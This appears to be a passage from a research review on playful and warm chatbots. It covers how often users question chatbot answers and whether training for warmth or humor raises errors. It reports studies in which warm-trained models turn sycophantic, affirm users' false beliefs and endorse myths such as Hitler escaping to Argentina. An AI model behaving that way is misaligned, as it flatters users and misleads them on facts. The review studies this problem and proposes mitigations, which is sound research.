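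Biswas and Lin paired each chatbot answer with the user's next message, which gave them 489,283 labeled exchanges. In 368,644 of these, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that they could have questioned. A language model sorted these responses into three kinds. Users were "checking" if they asked for evidence, such as a source, or for confirmation. They were "challenging" if they said the answer was wrong or proposed a different one. They were "accepting" if they carried on without doing either.

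Users checked or challenged 28.7 percent of the answers (30.3 percent in ShareChat and 25.2 percent in WildChat). One human reviewer looked at samples of the labels and agreed with 89 percent of the checking labels and 92 percent of the challenging labels. The reviewer didn't measure how many checks and challenges the model missed, so the true rate could be higher.

Scrutiny varied widely between conversations. Biswas and Lin looked at conversations with at least five answers that users could have questioned. In the most skeptical tenth of these, users questioned more than 70 percent of the answers. Conversations that began with a request for technical help were more likely to be in this group (14.0 percent) than those about writing (5.2 percent). This is unsurprising, since users can see immediately when code doesn't run, while whether a paragraph is dull may be a matter of taste.

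Users were also 25.5 percentage points more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the previous one. Differences between users could produce this gap even if questioning one answer had no effect on whether they questioned the next. If one user questions nearly everything and another almost nothing, most questioned answers in their combined data will follow other questioned answers, because nearly all of them come from the first user.

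Biswas and Lin therefore compared answers within the same conversation. The carry-over shrank to between −3 and +8 points, depending on the method and conversation length. Most of the original pattern came from differences between conversations, such as who the user was, what they wanted and how well the chatbot was doing.

The same numbers apply to acceptance, because this analysis counts an answer as accepted if the user doesn't question it. Accepting one answer therefore did little to make a user accept the next, which counts against the idea that users quickly get into the habit of accepting answers. It is weaker evidence about slow changes, because Biswas and Lin followed conversations rather than people. They couldn't see whether someone who had used a chatbot for a year checked it less than in the first week.

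Conversation logs also miss much of users' scrutiny. A user may doubt an answer without saying so, or may look it up elsewhere, find it is right and move on to the next question, which counts as accepting it. Chat logs can't record such searches, though the browser extension in the warm-chatbot experiment did. Biswas and Lin also had to leave out answers that users didn't reply to, including those that made users give up on the chatbot or leave to check.

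Biswas and Lin didn't grade the chatbots' accuracy, so we can't tell from the logs whether people questioned correct or incorrect answers, or whether 28.7 percent was too little scrutiny or too much.

Most importantly for playful rapport, Biswas and Lin recorded 11 features of the answers, such as links, disclaimers and expressions of uncertainty, but not jokes or friendliness. Researchers could add jokes to the list, but they would need to label them carefully. A user who replies "did you get that from a fortune cookie?" is both joking and checking. Counting this only as banter would make playful users seem less critical than they are.

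### How often do people joke with chatbots?

Joking seldom seems to be the main reason people use chatbots. Research cited in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that most messages to ChatGPT ask for information or practical guidance. But such counts sort messages by topic, so they would miss jokes made in passing, such as when a user makes fun of a chatbot's cooking while asking for a recipe. Playful rapport may consist mostly of these jokes.

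Research on Alexa shows more about the kinds of playful requests people make than about how common they are. Shani and colleagues studied 400 shopping requests that annotators had already marked as "playing around", including orders for absurd things or absurd amounts. They also searched a week of ordinary traffic for more than 1,400 playful patterns. They found many of the jokes they had expected, but not others, such as trying to buy a country. Neither method was designed to estimate what share of all requests were playful.

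People sometimes joke even with assistants designed for work. Shani and colleagues mention a chatbot that Liao and colleagues built to help new employees, who tended to enjoy playing with it. An employee might tease such a chatbot and then ask it about health insurance, and that mix of banter and serious questions matters here.

The public collections may contain less banter than ordinary use does. Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) note in *COMPANIONSIM* that collections such as WildChat include many attempts to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules and few social exchanges like those people have with companion chatbots. ShareChat could contain more banter than ordinary use, since people may be more likely to share a conversation that made them laugh. Even if Biswas and Lin had coded humor, their data might not have shown how often people banter or how they behave when they do.

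### Do trusting users joke more?

If researchers found that users who joke with chatbots accept more of their answers, joking might have made these users less careful, but people who already trust a chatbot may also be more inclined to joke with it. Existing trust could produce a large gap even if joking had no effect. In a hypothetical group, 100 trusting users accept 80 percent of a chatbot's answers, and 100 wary users accept 40 percent. Half of the trusting users joke with it, compared with a tenth of the wary ones. The users who joke would then accept 73 percent of the answers on average, and those who don't would accept 54 percent.

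There is some reason to suspect that people check less as they get to know a chatbot. In the German study of a voice assistant, the people who trusted the assistant most also found it funniest and already had the best opinion of AI. Anthis and colleagues asked 628 Americans to read simulated conversations with chatbots, and frequent AI users rated the chatbots as more likable and trustworthy. Regular use may have taught them to trust AI, or they may use it often because they trust it. People who have bad experiences with a chatbot also tend to stop using it, so its long-term users tend to be those who were satisfied with it.

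The task could mislead researchers in the same way. People are more relaxed when little depends on the answer, so they may joke more and check less while planning a party than while reading a lease. The quality of the answers matters too, because someone who has just fixed their computer with a chatbot's help may feel like joking with it and also has some reason to trust it.

The correlation could also hide a real effect. Shani and colleagues suggest that people joke with assistants partly to enjoy feeling superior to them, as when they ask Alexa whether it is afraid of the dark. Someone who teases a chatbot because they think it is stupid probably won't trust much of what it says. If many joking users are like this, they might still check its answers more than other users do, even if banter makes each of them somewhat less careful.

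Such distortions can be large. Biswas and Lin found that most of a 25-point pattern disappeared when they compared answers within the same conversation. A link between joking and acceptance could shrink just as much. Researchers could test this the same way, by checking whether a user questions fewer answers after the joking starts than before. This would remove differences between users, but it wouldn't show that joking causes any drop, because people may start joking when they decide that a chatbot knows what it is talking about.

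To rule this out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a playful chatbot or an equally friendly but serious one, and follow them over time. They could run the study for several weeks and insert the same kinds of errors at the beginning and the end. If familiarity alone lowers scrutiny, both groups should catch fewer errors by the end. If banter adds to the effect, the number caught should fall faster in the playful group.

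## Can a chatbot be playful without costing accuracy or scrutiny?

A chatbot can probably joke without getting more answers wrong, but there is little direct evidence. More is known about warmth. In one large experiment, training five models to sound friendlier led them to make more mistakes and agree more often with users' false beliefs. If training for playfulness has the same side effect, users would need to scrutinize a playful chatbot more, when they may be scrutinizing it less. There are ways to reduce both problems, but most of the evidence for them comes from chatbots that don't joke.

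### Warmer models and their mistakes

In the trivia experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the warm and neutral chatbots gave the same answers in different words. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether a model's answers get worse when it is trained to sound warm.

The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o make the chatbot's replies warmer, for example by adding empathy, informal language and validation, without changing their meaning. They then trained five models, ranging from a small version of Meta's Llama to GPT-4o, on the new replies.

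The researchers gave the original and warm versions of each model the same questions. The original models got between 4 and 35 percent wrong, depending on the test.

| Test | Questions | Rise in wrong answers after warmth training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 500 | 8.6 points |
| Common falsehoods | 500 | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and other disinformation | 125 | 5.4 points |
| Trivia | 500 | 4.9 points |

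The average rise was 7.4 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, and the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* repeats that range, so news reports may lead readers to overestimate the typical effect.

The university's article also gives the answers of an original model and its warm version to a question about whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original replied that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm version's reply began, "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together," and stated that declassified documents supported the story. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), a warm model's reply called it "fascinating" that coughing could sometimes bring relief during a heart attack.

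The researchers also added short personal statements to the questions. When users said they were sad, the gap between warm and original models grew from 7.4 to 11.9 points. When users expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it, the gap shrank to 5.2 points. Happiness, anger and closeness to the model made no significant difference. Closeness is the most like rapport, but a single sentence expressing it is a poor stand-in for a long, friendly conversation.

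Some questions also included a false belief, such as "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." On these questions, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion. Overall, the warm models were about 40 percent more likely to affirm a false belief.

Nobody had trained these models to agree with users. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting others, so a model that learns from human writing may pick up both habits together. Learning to sound warm could then make the model sycophantic as a side effect.

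A chatbot's sycophancy does the most damage when the user is already mistaken. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic with a less sycophantic one. On questions that contained a misconception, the sycophantic chatbot gave the more accurate answer 23 percent of the time and the other chatbot 68 percent. On open-ended questions, the figures were 45 and 52.5 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A developer who tested a friendly chatbot only on questions without misconceptions could therefore miss much of the harm from sycophancy.

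### Is warmth to blame?

Retraining a model on almost anything can make it worse at other tasks. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be "cold", meaning direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 percent of conditions.

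Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that this comparison isn't enough, because the cold replies were also rewritten. They trained three models on a larger set of conversations from the same source, once with warm replies and once with the original replies. The table shows their results in percentage points, averaged across the three models.

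| Test | Change in accuracy, original replies | Change in accuracy, warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Common falsehoods | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| Trivia | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| Medical knowledge | −5.0 | −5.3 |

The models lost about as much accuracy without the warm rewriting as with it. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between the training conversations, which were long and varied, and the tests, which consisted mostly of single questions.

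Both teams could be partly right. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations and mostly small models, so the retraining itself may have done more damage. In the other experiment, training on cold replies may have helped, since learning to be direct could make a model more accurate. Training the same models on warm, cold and original replies would help settle this.

Shi and colleagues' results are less informative about sycophancy. On their sycophancy test, the three models gave sycophantic answers more than 93 percent of the time before any retraining, so warmth could hardly have raised that rate.

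Prompts provide separate evidence because they make a model warm without retraining it, so damage from retraining can't explain any drop in accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues found that prompts had smaller and less consistent effects than training, though a warm prompt lowered one model's accuracy by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs. Shi and colleagues found that a prompt telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply cut its trivia score from 73 to 62 percent. The scoring might explain this drop, if it marked some correct but chatty answers as wrong. The same prompt raised a small Llama model's math score from 39 to 65 percent but halved its medical reasoning score.

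Warmth therefore seems able to cause errors, but how many depends on the model, the task and how developers add the warmth. These experiments also used older or smaller models. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

### Does joking make a model less accurate?

Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models to be warm, not funny. A model trained to validate people's feelings may also learn to validate their mistakes, but one trained to tease people might not.

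Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing humor in *Steering at the Source*. They made two small models more humorous by adding a pattern to the models' internal activity as they wrote, a method called activation steering. The models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by no more than half a percent.

Stable MMLU scores are weak evidence that jokes are harmless. The scores stayed stable even when Izawa and colleagues steered the models so strongly that the output became incoherent. Most of the warm models in the Oxford experiment also kept their MMLU scores, although they made more mistakes in open-ended answers. A better test would be to ask a humorous model open-ended questions, some containing false beliefs, and check its answers.

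Izawa and colleagues also changed a model's personality by steering just three of its attention heads, small components that combine information from different parts of a text. This damaged coherence less than steering the model more broadly. The result suggests that developers might be able to adjust humor without disturbing much else, but it doesn't show that the jokes would be accurate.

Humor could introduce errors, because a punchline may need a fact that isn't true. On a help page about ChatGPT's personalities, OpenAI shows how each would answer the question "Do ants farm fungi?" The playful one, called Quirky, replies that ants were running mushroom ranches "while dinosaurs were still wandering around". This is doubtful, because biologists generally date the start of ant farming to about the time the dinosaurs died out, or later. The other sample answers don't mention dinosaurs. The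 example shows how a joke can add a claim that the user never asked about, though one example can't show that playful answers contain more errors.

### When errors and acceptance rise together

Suppose a neutral chatbot gets 10 of every 100 answers wrong, and a user accepts half of the wrong ones, or five false claims. A friendlier chatbot might get 17 wrong, and the user might accept 60 percent of them, or about ten. These figures are invented, but the increases are similar to those researchers found for warmer chatbots.

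| | Wrong answers per 100 | Share of wrong answers accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| More errors only | 17 | 50% | 8.5 |
| More acceptance only | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| More errors and more acceptance | 17 | 60% | 10.2 |

The number of errors rises by 70 percent and the acceptance rate by 20 percent. Together, these increases slightly more than double the number of false claims the user accepts, because 1.7 times 1.2 is 2.04.

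The true result could be worse, because users catch some errors less often than others. If the seven extra errors come from the chatbot agreeing with the user's own mistakes, the user has little reason to question them. A user who accepted 90 percent of those and 60 percent of the rest would accept 12.3 false claims. But some of these would be beliefs the user already held, and for those the harm would be a missed correction rather than a new mistake.

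To measure the combined effect of playfulness on a model's errors and on users' acceptance of its answers, researchers would need to let people question a playful and a serious model freely, then count the false claims they believe afterward. An experiment that gives everyone the same answers can measure only the change in acceptance, while a test of the model alone can measure only the change in errors.

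### What developers say they want

OpenAI wants its models to be playful in moderation. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) calls for "context-appropriate humor, playfulness, or gentle wit". It also wants an assistant to sound like a colleague by default, rather than a close friend. For example, the assistant shouldn't answer "Hello" with "Yo! What's up?", but it may give that reply to a user who opens with "yooooooooo".

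When a user says they are sad and asks how the assistant is, OpenAI doesn't want it to joke that cosmic rays have been flipping its bits and getting it down, because the assistant would be pretending to have feelings. The imagined chatbot that keeps a night-light on in the server room might be doing the same.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that an assistant may adapt its tone to the conversation without being told to, but should change its standards of truthfulness and objectivity only if someone explicitly asks. Those standards shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes". By this rule, teasing can make the assistant more casual but shouldn't make it more willing to agree with the user's factual claims.

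OpenAI's Model Spec also prohibits sycophancy. OpenAI wants the assistant to be a firm sounding board rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". In August 2026, it updated the spec to clarify how assistants should respond to false premises, which the warm models handled especially badly, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully meet these goals. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and reported that they were often sycophantic and rarely too cold.

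Users can choose how playful ChatGPT is. Its Quirky personality uses jokes and unusual metaphors, while its Cynical personality is sarcastic and often teases. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* also describes a separate setting for adjusting warmth. OpenAI tells users that a personality changes how ChatGPT communicates, not what it can do. Even if that is true, it doesn't guarantee that the answers are accurate, as with the warm models in the Oxford experiment.

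Anthropic, which makes Claude, has also favored a friendly style. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2024 document in which the company called a "warm relationship" with users a goal.

Developers may also judge humor without checking the facts around it. *LikeBench* (2025), a benchmark of how likable models are, gives a model a top score for humor if its jokes suit the user's taste, come at the right time and draw on the user's earlier jokes. A developer could improve this score without noticing that the model's answers were getting worse.

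### Keeping jokes apart from claims

The simplest remedy is for a chatbot to finish its answer before joking. Bless and Mackie's experiment suggests that a joke may do less harm once the user has had a chance to judge the answer.

Xie and colleagues found that customers also liked jokes better during casual chat than in the middle of a task. Keeping jokes separate from tasks could therefore please users as well as protect them, though no one in these experiments had to spot a chatbot's mistakes.

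OpenAI says a ChatGPT personality such as Friendly shouldn't shape the result when a user asks for computer code or an email. But the Quirky personality is meant to give "real answers" an imaginative framing, including metaphors and stories. A user who reads that ants ran mushroom ranches among the dinosaurs has to work out which parts are facts.

A developer could have Quirky answer the question about ants plainly, then joke about the ranches. This would make it clearer which claims are meant as fact, and make users less likely to dismiss a true one because it sounds silly. It wouldn't help if the playful mood from earlier jokes carried over to the next question.

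### Dropping the playful tone when stakes are high

Shi and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to match its tone to the task. They trained models on 4,803 examples with a direct tone for math, logic and law, a firm tone for resisting sycophancy, a professional tone for medicine and safety, and a warm tone for emotional support. They also trained a version of each model to be warm in every case.

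All three models did better when they matched their tone to the task than when they were always warm, on a test of whether a model sticks to what it believes under pressure. Compared with the original models, their scores changed by −8, +20 and −6 percentage points with the varied tone, and fell by 23, 9 and 13 points when they were always warm. The test had only 125 questions. The result also complicates Shi and colleagues' argument that warmth isn't the root of the problem, although they didn't include a version with no particular tone in this comparison.

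With the varied tone, the small Llama model's score for writing code fell by 11 points, while the always-warm version's score rose by 7. The varied tone reduced Llama's sycophancy only slightly, from about 96 to 90 percent of answers.

Playfulness may also spread beyond the situations that developers intend. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company rewarded a playful style while training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. The rewards happened to favor metaphors about goblins and gremlins. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. During training, the metaphors increased at almost the same rate in responses without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026.

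A stray mention of a goblin is harmless, and OpenAI didn't report any loss of accuracy. But if a verbal habit can spread this way, a playful tone could too, and it could turn up in an answer about chest pain. After training a chatbot for humor, developers would need to test it on serious questions instead of assuming that it will switch tones correctly.

The chatbot also has to recognize when the stakes are high. A frightened user may ask about a symptom jokingly, or a user may ask about a drug dose during a trivia game. A model that copies the user's tone would keep joking in both cases, so the chatbot should give more weight to the subject of a question than to its tone.

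Telling a chatbot to put accuracy first only partly solves the problem. In the *FIGS* tests, such an instruction reduced sycophancy in all eight models, but it made seven of them more likely to withhold support that the user deserved. A chatbot that stops joking about someone's illness shouldn't start lecturing them, since it can stay kind and still disagree.

### Stating uncertainty and showing sources

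OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec tells the assistant to express uncertainty whenever that uncertainty should change what the user does, and to be more explicit when the stakes are high. It ranks a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one, but it discourages hedging everything by ranking a confident right answer above a hedged right one.

Warnings of uncertainty are most useful when they appear mainly on wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot gets 17 of 100 answers wrong and says it is unsure about 20. If 12 of those 20 are wrong, a user who checks only those 20 can catch 12 mistakes. If the chatbot expresses uncertainty about 20 answers at random, the user can expect to catch about three.

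In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, inconsistent explanations worked as this kind of warning because they gave people a reason to doubt the wrong answers.

A playful chatbot could easily make its warnings less useful by turning them into jokes. In the film chatbot experiment, people gave self-defeating humor nearly equal ratings for being friendly and for being self-defeating. If a chatbot says "Don't trust me, I'm basically a toaster with opinions," the user may laugh without learning which claim is uncertain. If it says "I'm not sure about the species," the reply is duller, but the user knows what to check.

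Sources also helped in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. A source is useful only if the user can find the passage that supports the claim. Even then, many people won't look for it, just as many in the trivia experiment never opened an ordinary website.

OpenAI mentions references for factual claims in its description of only one ChatGPT personality, Efficient. Users who want jokes should be able to get sources too. Those who pick Quirky may need sources more, if the jokes make it harder to tell which claims are serious.

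### Having the user answer first

Developers can also ask users to commit to an answer before they see the chatbot's. Buçinca and colleagues tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with other designs that push people to think before accepting an AI's advice. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, which gives companies little reason to adopt them.

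Later research suggests that committing to an answer first offers limited protection. In one of the experiments on assistants that were consistently right or wrong, students knew the assistant had a good record, and it talked most of them out of correct answers they had already given with confidence.

Users who answer a question before the chatbot does can see when the two answers disagree. A user who has guessed "dolphins" will notice when the chatbot says "elephants", while one who hasn't guessed may not notice anything to question. Someone who knows nothing about the subject gains less, because a random guess gives them no good reason to doubt the chatbot.

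Users might find this remedy easier to put up with as a game than as a form that makes them type an answer before they can continue. The chatbot could ask for a guess and bet an imaginary cookie on its own answer. Researchers could test whether the game keeps the benefit, or whether users become so keen to see the chatbot's answer that they guess without thinking.

### The case for playfulness

A dull chatbot can also leave users worse off, because people who stop reading or leave will miss warnings and corrections. The exercise chatbot's jokes made people more engaged, and humorous posts made people with little interest in politics more attentive to the serious posts around them. Attention isn't the same as scrutiny, but users have to take in a claim before they can test it.

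In a study by Shani and colleagues, 101 people asked an assistant called Shirley 1,173 questions, most of which were playful and treated it as a person. In their comments, participants said they liked having humanlike, playful conversations. Such enjoyment could bring people back to a chatbot whether its advice is good or bad, so the value of engagement depends on accuracy.

Banter might also make it easier for users to disagree with a chatbot. Asking "did you get that from a fortune cookie?" can feel less rude than saying "that's wrong." If a chatbot teases its users and takes teasing well, they may feel free to question it. It could also encourage this by offering a point for every mistake they catch.

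Joking would do little to make people more willing to contradict a chatbot if they already feel free to do so. Heyselaar found no sign that people softened their criticism of a computer tutor, and some people joke with assistants because they enjoy feeling superior. Jokes might still help users who hesitate to disagree because the chatbot seems to know more than they do.

The experiments with film, exercise and customer-service chatbots measured satisfaction, engagement or behavior, not how often users disputed an answer. Researchers could test whether banter helps users spot mistakes by comparing how often people challenge right and wrong answers from a playful chatbot and from an equally friendly serious one. If banter increased challenges to right and wrong answers equally, it would make users more argumentative but no better at telling which answers were wrong.

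The chatbot's response to a challenge matters as much as the user's willingness to make one. A sycophantic chatbot might joke along and abandon a correct answer, while another might make a new joke instead of addressing the challenge. For teasing to improve what users believe, the chatbot has to recheck the claim, explain what it found and keep its answer if it was right.
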